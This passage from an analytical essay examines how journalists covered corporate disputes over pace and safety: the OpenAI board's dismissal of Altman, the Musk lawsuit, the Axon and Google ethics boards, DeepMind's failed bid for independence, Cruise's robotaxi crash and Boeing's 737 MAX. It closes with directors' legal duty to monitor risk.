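OpenAI's directors accused Altman of misleading them, so reporters could not cover the dispute without discussing his character. The same was true of the trial over Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no decisive document after two weeks of testimony, and quoted Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers as saying that the trial "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe".

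Much of this reporting would count as strategy framing under Aalberg and colleagues' indicators, because it deals with motives and personality. Such details can displace coverage of the candidates' policies in an election, but they may be the best evidence available in a dispute about candour. Murati's testimony about the disputed legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo is personal, but it bears directly on whether directors could rely on what Altman told them.

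Reporters can ask whether a detail would change a reader's opinion of what the directors knew or could have known. A text message about the talks over Altman's return might change it. A diary entry about how much money a founder hoped to make would matter to Musk's claim about OpenAI's purpose, but much less to why the board dismissed Altman, and the seat cushions are irrelevant to both.

Covering a dispute about honesty as a contest between two people also carries a risk. If Musk and Altman accuse each other of lying, readers may decide that everyone involved is equally bad and stop looking at the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. OpenAI Leaves Both Sides Bruised* (2026) reported that both sides seemed to be giving up the moral high ground. Harris's *Takeaways from the trial* (2026), which looks back on a month of daily coverage for a local news service, uses the heading "A pox on both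 houses". An investor in Musk's rocket company told The San Juan Daily Star that "people hate both of them".

Research on strategy framing would predict these reactions, though they may also be a reasonable response to the testimony. The experiments tested people's opinions of politicians, so the results may not apply to an unelected figure like OpenAI's chief executive. But if readers conclude that all AI executives lie, they have no reason to care which companies' boards can detect it.

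### Where the stories come from

Very few people know what happened at a board meeting, and nearly all of them have an interest in how it is reported. Someone who leaks a document chooses which one to leak and when. A reporter who expects more leaks from the same person has a reason to stay on good terms, and may unintentionally go easy on them.

In The New Yorker's account, Brian Chesky helped Altman return partly through an organised effort to influence the coverage. Reporting on that effort in November 2023 would have been useful, because readers could have taken it into account when they read unnamed sources criticising the board. Researchers often regard stories about media tactics as a distraction from substance.

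Aalberg and colleagues cite a theory that the harder a presidential campaign tries to control what journalists report, the harder journalists try to report something else. OpenAI's directors stayed silent, so reporters had no such control to resist and depended on people who would talk.

Access also affects whom journalists treat as an expert. Ryazanov and colleagues describe earlier research on American and British coverage, which found that the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space, that the press favoured experts from industry over academics, and that only 6 per cent of the experts were women. In another study they describe, one journalist, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of 3,098 articles. A handful of reporters with good contacts at AI companies can therefore set the tone for a lot of coverage, so a company can influence that coverage by winning over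 only a few people.

The media writer Jeff Jarvis complained in September 2026 that news organisations treat "the self-serving heads of companies that make AI as experts and even intellectuals". *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story* (Downes, 2026) quoted the article and called it overstated and crude, "but it's not wrong". In a board dispute, this treatment gives a chief executive a reputation for understanding AI's future that directors, most of whom the public has never heard of, cannot match.

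Universities also offer sources to journalists unprompted. When Musk testified, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) suggested Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who could discuss the limits of self-regulation by technology companies. Her field was closer to the public stakes Roth wanted to read about than anything in the two men's text messages. Tip sheets like this make it easy for a reporter on deadline to quote such an expert, but they favour experts whose universities have press offices.

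### OpenAI's dealings with the press

OpenAI has also become a business partner, an opponent in court and a competitor of the organisations that cover it. The Associated Press agreed in July 2023 to license articles to OpenAI. In 2024, OpenAI signed licensing deals with the Financial Times, The Atlantic, News Corp (which owns The Wall Street Journal), Vox Media (which then owned The Verge) and Condé Nast (which owns The New Yorker and Wired).

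Others have sued, including The New York Times, which filed a case against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the Times accused them of using millions of its articles to train chatbots that now compete with it, and held them responsible for "billions of dollars" in damage. The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet filed nearly identical claims two months later (Bauder, 2024, *Digital news outlets file lawsuit against OpenAI*).

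These ties could bias coverage for or against OpenAI. A publisher with a licence has income to protect, while one that is suing OpenAI might welcome coverage that makes OpenAI's managers look dishonest. Many newsrooms separate their reporters from the publisher's business interests, but readers can't check how well this works. Disclosure helps a little, as when The Intercept mentioned its own lawsuit in its article about the trial.

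The dates rule out some suspicions, since only the Associated Press among these publishers had a licence when the board dismissed Altman, and The New York Times reported on his quarrel with Toner a month before it sued. Publishers with licences later produced some of the most critical reporting. The Wall Street Journal published Keach Hagey's account of the missing safety approvals in 2025, after News Corp's deal, and The New Yorker published its investigation in 2026, after Condé Nast's. Mathis called the investigation an "embarrassing profile" for Altman in *Why are Elon Musk and Sam Altman clashing in court?*.

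Two prominent articles are weak evidence about subtler effects, such as an editor never assigning a story. Neither Stanusch and Rogers nor Ryazanov and colleagues tried to measure whether licences or lawsuits affect coverage, and the articles in the second study predate the first licence. A proper test would compare how each publisher's coverage changed after its deal with how coverage changed over the same months at publishers without a deal. It would need to count stories about OpenAI's failings as well as judge their tone, since a conflict of interest might mainly lead publishers to run fewer of them.

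In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live online talk show about technology and business. In a message to staff published by OpenAI (2026), Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, praised the show's "strong editorial instincts". Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that TBPN would keep its editorial independence, and quoted Altman saying he didn't expect its hosts "to go any easier on us".

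That promise is hard to reconcile with the show's place in the company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Tech Talk Show TBPN in Rare Move Into Media* (2026) reported that the show would answer to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose job includes defending OpenAI's interests. The hosts may well keep joking about Altman, but another dispute between him and his board would be a real test of the promise, because the directors might want to explain themselves on a show owned by the company he runs.

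Musk has a different kind of power over coverage because he owns X. Futrelle (2026) wrote in The Nation that TBPN gets most of its audience on X, and that Musk has reportedly used the platform's algorithm to reduce traffic to news outlets he dislikes. If so, Musk, a party to the lawsuit, could affect how many people saw reporting about it.

### Does coverage change what companies do?

The best-known evidence that press coverage can influence companies comes from Russia. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied Russian companies between 1999 and 2002, when managers and large shareholders often enriched themselves at the expense of small shareholders. Hermitage, an investment fund, fought these abuses by giving the details to foreign journalists. They found that the fund's lobbying increased coverage in the British and American press, and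 that companies were more likely to reverse an abuse when that press covered it.

A simple comparison could mislead, because the worst abuses might attract the most coverage and also be the most likely to provoke a court or regulator. The three economists therefore used Hermitage's shareholdings at the start of the period to help predict coverage. The fund had bought those shares before the abuses took place, so its holdings did not depend on how bad a later abuse was. The effect remained when they predicted coverage this way.

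The method works only if Hermitage's ownership did not help reverse abuses except through press coverage. That is a strong assumption, since an angry investor can also sue or complain privately to officials. Still, the proposed explanation is plausible. Coverage hurt the companies' reputations abroad, where they wanted to raise money, and pushed Russian regulators to act.

In *Watchdog or Lapdog?*, Bednar (2012) studied American companies and distinguished between directors who are formally independent and those who also have no social ties to the chief executive. Companies with more formally independent boards received more favourable coverage, even when their directors had such ties. Chief executives of companies with favourable coverage tended to be paid more and were less likely to be dismissed. These are associations, and good management might explain both the coverage and the job security.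 But they suggest that journalists can reward companies for appearing to have independent oversight, and so help protect chief executives from actual oversight.

Neither study applies well to OpenAI in November 2023. In Russia, newspaper coverage alerted distant investors and officials to abuses they might otherwise have missed. The people who could hurt OpenAI's board were its own staff and Microsoft, who would have known without press coverage that Altman had gone. Reports of the talks and of the growing number of signatures may have sped up his return by convincing waverers that he would win, but he probably would have returned anyway.

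The Russian study is more useful for understanding who supplies the information. Hermitage was an investor exposing the people in charge. At OpenAI, friends of the dismissed chief executive used the same method against the directors who were supposed to supervise him. Publicity seems to strengthen whichever side has a story to give reporters and an audience that can punish its opponents, whether or not it has the better case.

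A later episode at OpenAI fits the Russian pattern much better. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees it would not enforce those terms. Piper had documents, the practice was hard to defend, and current and prospective employees who read about it could choose to work elsewhere.

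Bednar's findings apply more to what companies do after a dispute. When a company appoints well-known independent directors or announces a safety committee, journalists have a clear, easily checked fact to report. It is much harder to find out whether those directors would ever reject a chief executive's launch date, and journalists publish the favourable articles before anyone knows.

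## What happened when ethics boards opposed Google and Axon?

Axon, the American maker of Tasers and police body cameras, paused work on a Taser-equipped drone in June 2022 as nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned. The advisers had no legal power over the company, and they lost their influence there by stopping the project. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists the board as a failure alongside Google's external AI council of 2019. But Google's council never opposed anything, because it collapsed before its first meeting in a quarrel over who its members were.

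### Axon's board and the drone vote

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise it on how AI products for the police might affect civil rights. The members included law professors, engineers and activists. The board held two official meetings a year, and Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. The Policing Project at New York University's law school did the board's research and drafted its reports.

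Axon followed some of its ethics board's early advice but rejected other recommendations. In 2019 it agreed to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, and it also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media.

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board that it was planning a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) describes the board's study of the idea, which considered only situations where police face an armed person who is dangerous to approach. Officers in that position often used guns because Tasers then reached 25 feet at most.

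The members first designed a limited trial with every safeguard they wanted, then voted on whether it should go ahead. A human would decide each time whether to fire, and the weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. All but one member also wanted elected lawmakers to approve the drone before a police force could use it.

In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against the trial. The minority pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities. The majority doubted that police would follow them. The United States has about 18,000 police agencies, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired by one often find work at another. The evidence on ordinary Tasers was mixed. One study of Chicago's police found that officers used force 10 per cent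 more often after they got Tasers, and did not use their guns less.

The majority's argument is stronger against selling the drone widely than against a small trial, which could have been limited to well-run police forces. But a successful trial would have made wide sales hard to resist, which worried some members.

### The announcement and the resignations

On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, guided by networks of live cameras. The ethics board had not yet explained its vote to Axon and heard of the plan only shortly before the public did. Barry Friedman, the board's chair, said he had "begged Rick not to go public" without consulting the members, according to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned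 Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

The board had never evaluated drones in schools, and several members thought the idea was impractical. Mass shooters often wear body armour, which can defeat a Taser, and a drone would need a way to get through closed doors. Schools might also use the cameras to punish pupils for minor offences.

Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board announced their resignations on 6 June. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and had rushed ahead in a way that struck many of them as "trading on the tragedy" of recent shootings.

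Only eight members had voted against the trial, so at least one member who had supported it also resigned. Being bypassed evidently mattered to some members as much as the drone did. Still, this was a dispute over pace, because Axon's advisers, unlike OpenAI's directors in 2023, had clearly asked the company to hold back a particular product.

Smith replied that he had meant to "initiate a conversation" (Balsamo, 2022, *Company halts plans for Taser drone*, Associated Press). He called it unfortunate that members had withdrawn "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions".

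His first point is hard to reconcile with what Axon had announced. In the company's press release, headlined *Axon Announces TASER Drone Development to Address Mass Shootings*, Smith invited public discussion but also said Axon would "begin formal product development". Police Magazine reported that Axon planned a working prototype in 2023 and a full system in 2024. As for the technical questions, Axon had not heard the board's reasons because Smith made his announcement before the members could present them.

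### What Axon did after the pause

In September 2022, Axon announced a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it. The Markup found that the old board's reports were no longer on Axon's website.

By January 2023 Smith was again trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to support armed drones, according to Friedman and colleagues. That July Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. A foundation that owned Axon shares proposed that the company drop the Taser drone. Axon replied that police could probably have used such a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings, but did not share its analysis when The Markup asked. In September 2023 a spokesperson said that Axon was still exploring the idea but had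 nothing to sell.

Axon followed the board's advice on facial recognition for longer. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing the technology on Axon body cameras (Edmonton Police Service, *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition*, 2025). An Associated Press (AP) report in the Daily Herald quotes Smith calling the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch. Friedman told the AP that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or expert vetting.

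Axon agreed in November 2026 to invest $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). The two companies are promoting drones that fly to emergencies ahead of officers, so the deal is not evidence that Axon has revived the Taser drone.

### Google's council

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members were to discuss hard questions under Google's AI principles, such as those about facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google planned to hold four meetings that year and publish a summary of the discussions.

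Within days one member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined his seat. Google employees then published an open letter against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Fortune (2019) quoted them describing her views as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outsiders signed the letter, according to Common Dreams (2019).

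Some staff also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a company developing autonomous systems for the defence industry. Thousands of employees had earlier protested against Google's work on drone imaging for the US Air Force, and her appointment reopened that argument.

On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council. Walker's post now carries a note that the council "can't function as we wanted" in "the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions.

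The dispute was not about releasing an AI system, and the council had not yet given any advice that Google could have ignored. The letter called for Google to remove one member, James. She lost her seat, but so did several AI ethics experts to whom the letter had not objected.

### How the press told the two stories

Early reports on Axon focused on safety and on how the company treated its advisers. Reuters published the first on 5 June. *Exclusive-Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022) quoted Smith at length, along with Wael Abd-Almageed, a board member who said that he and eight colleagues were resigning. It also cited two other members who were about to leave. Balsamo's report the next day relied on Smith, Friedman and the joint statement.

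Neither report quoted any of the three members who stayed or identified anyone who had voted for the trial, so readers heard the argument that the drone might save lives mainly from Smith, who wanted to sell it. An independent supporter of the trial would have made that argument more credible.

Reuters was also clearer about the order of events. Balsamo wrote that Axon halted the project on Monday after the resignations, but Dastin and Dave had already reported the pause on Sunday, before the members published their statement. Smith mentioned the departures in his comments that day, so he knew about them when he announced the pause.

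Political conflict dominated the coverage of Google's council. MIT Technology Review's headline cited "blowback over a conservative member", although the employees' letter objected to particular views about trans people and immigrants, not to conservatism in general. Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* described a "dramatic outcry" over the panel's makeup and quoted Google's statement. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, presented the closure as a win for "worker power" and quoted Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher who supported the campaign, condemning "ethics-washing that makes room for bigotry".

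The political framing was mostly fair, because the dispute was about membership, but it left little room for the issues the council was supposed to discuss. Vox, which broke the news of the closure, gave those issues more attention. An extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* covers the petition alongside concerns about military AI and how AI could help authoritarian governments.

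The Markup's article on Axon, published 15 months after the resignations, was the most useful of these reports for judging whether the pressure had worked. Its reporters interviewed former advisers and checked what had happened to the new council, the drone project and the old board's reports, none of which a same-day story could have included.

### What advisers can do without legal power

Schuett and colleagues describe several ways to pressure a company that is free to ignore its ethics board. Members can publish their advice or resign, employees can threaten to leave, and shareholders can campaign.

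Axon's ethics board members had limited freedom to publish because they had signed agreements not to reveal private information about future products. Axon had agreed to a public report on the drone vote, but after the resignations the members could safely discuss only what the company had already disclosed. Smith's announcement and Axon's patent filings gave them plenty to write about. They would have found it much harder to embarrass him if he had developed the drone quietly.

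Their resignations were effective partly because nine well-known experts left together after several years of working with Axon. Axon also lost little by backing down. Friedman thought the product was at least a couple of years away, so the company had no finished drones to write off. Advisers who resigned over a finished AI model, with customers waiting for it, would probably find it harder to change the company's decision.

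Axon also faced pressure from people who complained on social media. EFF (2022), a digital rights group whose surveillance litigation director was one of the nine who resigned, also thanked them. Smith attributed the pause to "feedback" in general. Given his Sunday statement, the resignations probably contributed, but nobody outside Axon can say how much.

Members can carry out a threat to resign only once. While on the board, they learned what Axon was thinking of building and could object early. After they left, the board disbanded, and by the time of the Edmonton trial Friedman could only criticise the company from outside. The pause had begun to weaken within about seven months, when Smith was promoting armed drones again. By contrast, Axon kept facial recognition off its cameras for six years after the board advised against it, although it might have waited for better technology anyway.

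Even so, the members were probably right to resign. If they had stayed after Smith broke the promise to consult them, Axon would have learned that it could break such promises without consequences.

### What a better design would have changed

Schuett and colleagues set out five choices for a company that wants an ethics board: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources.

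The dispute at Google was over the council's membership. "How to Design an AI Ethics Board" suggests that a special committee should often choose the first members, as happened at Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. A committee with enough time might have foreseen the objections to James and Gibbens. It might still have appointed them, since Google wanted "diverse perspectives", but Google could then at least have explained how they were chosen. A better selection process might have allowed the council to hold its first meeting, but it would not have given the members any power over a release.

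The obvious change at Axon would have been to make the board's decisions binding. A company can do this by signing a contract with a separate legal entity, though if it breaks the contract, the worst legal consequence is liability for the breach. Schuett and colleagues expected most companies to refuse to give up that much control. When they wrote, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions.

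A binding vote would have blocked the police trial but not necessarily the school drones, which Axon never submitted to the board. To guarantee the board a vote on those, the contract would also have had to require Axon to submit every armed drone before announcing it. Schuett and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which the company's directors can override the ethics board only with the same majority by which it voted. After the board's eight-to-four vote, two-thirds of Axon's directors would have had to support the project, so the people with formal authority would have had to take a position on the drone.

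It would have been easier for Axon to let its ethics board take objections directly to those directors. Friedman appealed to Smith, the person whose plan he wanted to stop. The directors could have overruled Smith, but they might not have wanted to, because Axon's shares rose nearly 6 per cent on the announcement.

Meta's board is legally separate from the company and has several years of funding in advance. The same arrangement would have made Axon's board harder to replace and kept its reports online whatever Axon did to its own website. The board would still have depended on Axon for information about new products.

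None of these changes would have bound Axon's competitors. In July 2026, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that another company, Mithril Defense, was putting pepper-spraying drones into schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, had told The Markup three years earlier that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop".

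## How were disputes over speed and safety settled at DeepMind, Cruise and Boeing?

Google turned down DeepMind's request for independent oversight before anything had gone wrong. At Cruise and Boeing, the chief executives lost their jobs only after accidents had injured or killed people and regulators had taken the products out of service. There is no public sign that directors at any of these companies held back a release for safety before then.

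### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google has owned all of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, since it bought the company for $600 million in January 2014. As sole shareholder, it could choose the managers, set the budget and decide what to do with the research. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, had tried to limit that power. Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement put any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind might create under the control of an Ethics Board, on which all three founders reportedly had seats.

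An unnamed person familiar with the agreement told Hodson that it gave DeepMind solid legal backing. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it. Even as described, the agreement was narrow, because it covered a technology nobody had built. It gave the Ethics Board no obvious say over the products Google was already making from DeepMind's work.

DeepMind's health business had an independent panel to oversee it, but the panel could not stop Google from taking the business over. Suleyman set up DeepMind Health in 2016 to build an app that would warn hospital doctors when a patient got worse, and he appointed the Independent Review Panel because the work involved patients' records. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, which was roughly what Suleyman himself wanted from Google. According to people who knew of the exchange, Suleyman scoffed, though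 DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. Bracken left in December 2017. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, thought it was stronger than Bracken allowed, since its members were free to speak in public. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the health team, and the hospitals got three days' notice.

The DeepMind founders' larger aim was a separate legal structure for the whole laboratory. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had suggested the structure used by nonprofits because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Business Insider reported later that year that managers had told staff at a 2017 retreat in Scotland about a plan to separate from Google. Parmy Olson, who wrote the Journal's story, wrote in her 2024 book *Supremacy* that the proposed body was called a "global interest company". The dispute was over control, and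 reporters have not identified a particular system that the founders wanted to hold back and Google wanted to release.

In late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that talks over more independence from Google had ended. Google objected that independence made no sense after it had invested so much in the company, according to The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. DeepMind had lost £477 million in 2019. Oversight of its future work went to Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, staffed mostly by senior Google executives. Suleyman already sat on the council (Tech Brew, 2021). He had joined Google as a vice-president after a period of leave that followed complaints of bullying at DeepMind.

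In 2019, Hodson thought Hassabis had a good deal of leverage, because researchers were loyal to him and Google would not want to lose them to Facebook or Apple. OpenAI's staff used that kind of leverage in 2023, but Microsoft had offered them jobs and computing power. DeepMind's founders would have needed a backer willing to cover losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google would have kept everything they had already built. A source told Hodson that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had delayed the founders' payouts from the sale by two years, which gave them another reason to stay.

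### What newer accounts of DeepMind add

Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, adds an account of why the founders' caution faded. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so it is better evidence of how he saw events than of whether he was right. *Book review*, a post about the book on the forum LessWrong, describes Suleyman as the founder keenest to press Google for a safety board. It also quotes Mallaby's view that "the incentives for gradualism crumbled" once consumers had taken to ChatGPT. Hassabis told Mallaby five months later that "this is wartime".

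In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Google DeepMind (2023) presented the merger as a way to "accelerate our progress in AI" and to build more capable systems safely. Hassabis, who had spent years asking for more independence from Google, now led its effort to compete with other AI developers.

Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive of Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026 and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily management without that title and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan, for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu promised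 "absolute intention and velocity" in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

DeepMind was under pressure to move faster in 2026. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and the engineers blamed a failure to give coding enough priority. None of them mentioned a safety review. The arguments about ethics were about customers. Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Google kept the contract even though more than 580 employees signed a letter against it. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned after months of trying to change the policy from inside, and some London staff began a union drive.

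News outlets framed DeepMind's story differently as Google's position changed. The Wall Street Journal's 2021 report, as extracted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, presented the end of the talks as the latest case of technology giants tightening their control over AI. The Verge gave more space to the money involved. By 2026, Fortune was asking whether Google had lost its way in the AI race. *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, a follow-up newsletter (Sen, 2026), highlighted a former employee's remark that Hassabis was "known but not seen". This coverage used the strategic game frame, although Nolan's longer article also covered the military contracts in detail. All of these reports relied on unnamed insiders, so the founders' proposals are known only in outline.

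### Cruise and General Motors

General Motors (GM) owned about 79 per cent of Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board. Cruise also needed a driverless permit from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

People outside Cruise had disputed its pace for months before the crash. San Francisco's transport officials and fire chief objected that driverless cars blocked streets and got in the way of emergency crews. On 10 August 2023 the commission nevertheless voted three to one to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, and the DMV got Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation.

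There is much less evidence of a dispute over pace between Cruise and its owner, GM. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. GM's annual report for 2022 said Cruise aimed to deliver the service "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric", the measure that would decide when to expand. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that some employees thought Cruise had put speed ahead of safety, but by then the crash had happened. No public evidence shows that GM's directors asked Cruise to slow down.

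On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but ran over her. Exponent, an engineering firm that studied the data, concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. After hitting her, the taxi drove about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour, dragging her underneath, which an attentive driver would have avoided. Its software had wrongly recorded a collision from the side, and it was programmed to respond to such collisions by pulling over rather than stopping where it was.

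By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. At 6:45 a.m. the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his head of communications decided not to correct the company's press statement or show journalists the full video. Cruise staff then briefed the mayor's office, federal regulators and the DMV. They played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging, but a poor internet connection kept interrupting it. The staff did not mention what the officials might have missed.

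The day after the crash, while the cars were still carrying passengers, safety and engineering staff asked at an afternoon meeting of senior managers whether to ground the fleet. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, settled the matter themselves by saying no. This is the clearest internal dispute over pace in the case, though Luu, a programmer who published detailed notes on the later investigation, covers it in a single line.

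The federal regulator received the full video that afternoon. DMV officials later said they did not believe they had seen it on 3 October, and they got a copy ten days afterwards. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit.

### The investigation and the end of the taxi business

Cruise and GM jointly hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. Its lawyers interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the lawyers' report with the Public Utilities Commission and published it (Cruise, 2024), whereas OpenAI never published the findings on Altman's dismissal. The lawyers blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

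That last finding deserves some caution because the lawyers' clients were the companies under investigation, and the lawyers did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. A forensic review could not determine which video the DMV had seen. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The admission is compatible with the lawyers' finding, since a company can accept responsibility for a report without anyone proving that its leaders planned to deceive. But it makes bad internet connections a less convincing explanation than they seemed in January.

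GM intervened firmly once the cars were off the road. It sent its general counsel, Craig Glidden, to help run Cruise, and Vogt resigned on 19 November 2023. Carscoops counted nine senior departures, including Vogt's, and reported that Cruise cut 24 per cent of its workforce. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi business after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM blamed the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. It might have stopped the funding even without the crash, but more than a year without paying passengers probably made it harder for Cruise to compete with Waymo.

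The first news reports of the accident blamed the Cruise taxi and left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement hadn't mentioned it. Cruise's executives became so preoccupied with correcting this that, in the lawyers' judgement, it shaped what they told the government. One wrote to a colleague during the night that "we are under siege". The inaccurate coverage therefore influenced the company for the worse. Forbes then reported the dragging on 6 October, citing a local politician. Cruise had declined to comment and stood by its earlier statement.

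Coverage of the lawyers' report varied. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported that Cruise had not deliberately deceived regulators but had left out vital information. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) described how the video froze and the staff showing it stayed silent. Fortune (2024) mentioned allegations of a cover-up, while Insurance Journal's *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) stressed the damage to Barra's plan to turn GM into a transport company. Luu read five stories and suspected that four were written without reading the report. The sample is small, but this impression fits how little attention the refusal to ground the fleet received.

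### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's directors answered to public shareholders. Dennis Muilenburg was both chief executive and chairman until October 2019, so he led the board that supervised him. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's aircraft and could ground them.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It wanted airline pilots to be able to switch to the new model without expensive simulator training. The aircraft's new engines changed how it handled, so engineers added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading.

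In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's factory near Seattle, urged his superiors to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. They kept the line running, and he wrote to the board in February 2019. This dispute over production speed began before anyone had died, but it concerned the factory, and investigators put most of the blame for the crashes on the design of MCAS and the failure to tell pilots about it.

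A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. FAA analysts estimated soon afterwards that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had done so. Boeing's board dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, that December, shortly after the FAA complained that his timetable for returning the plane to service was unrealistic.

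Newspapers covered the engineering well but found Boeing's board harder to report on. The Wall Street Journal reported within weeks of the first crash, Lion Air's, that Boeing had not told pilots about MCAS. The Seattle Times explained the flaws in Boeing's safety analysis of the system a week after the second crash, and The New York Times traced the problem to the company's race with Airbus. David Calhoun, then the lead independent director, said in 2019 interviews that the board had met quickly after the Lion Air crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. Newspapers printed his account, but the records needed to check it emerged only later, through a shareholders' lawsuit.

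### The legal duty to monitor safety

In Delaware a director's duty of loyalty includes a duty to monitor the company. Chancellor William Allen set it out in 1996 in a case about Caremark, a health-care company accused of making illegal payments to doctors. He called a claim of this kind "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win. Under the test the Delaware Supreme Court adopted in 2006, plaintiffs have to show one of two things:

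- the directors made no good-faith attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks to the board
- the directors had such a system but consciously ignored the warnings it gave them

Both require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, and most company charters protect directors from paying damages for it anyway. Because the shareholders are suing on the company's behalf, they must also persuade a judge that the board cannot fairly decide whether to bring the case itself, usually by showing that at least half the directors face a serious risk of liability. They must do this before they can question witnesses or demand internal emails in the normal way.

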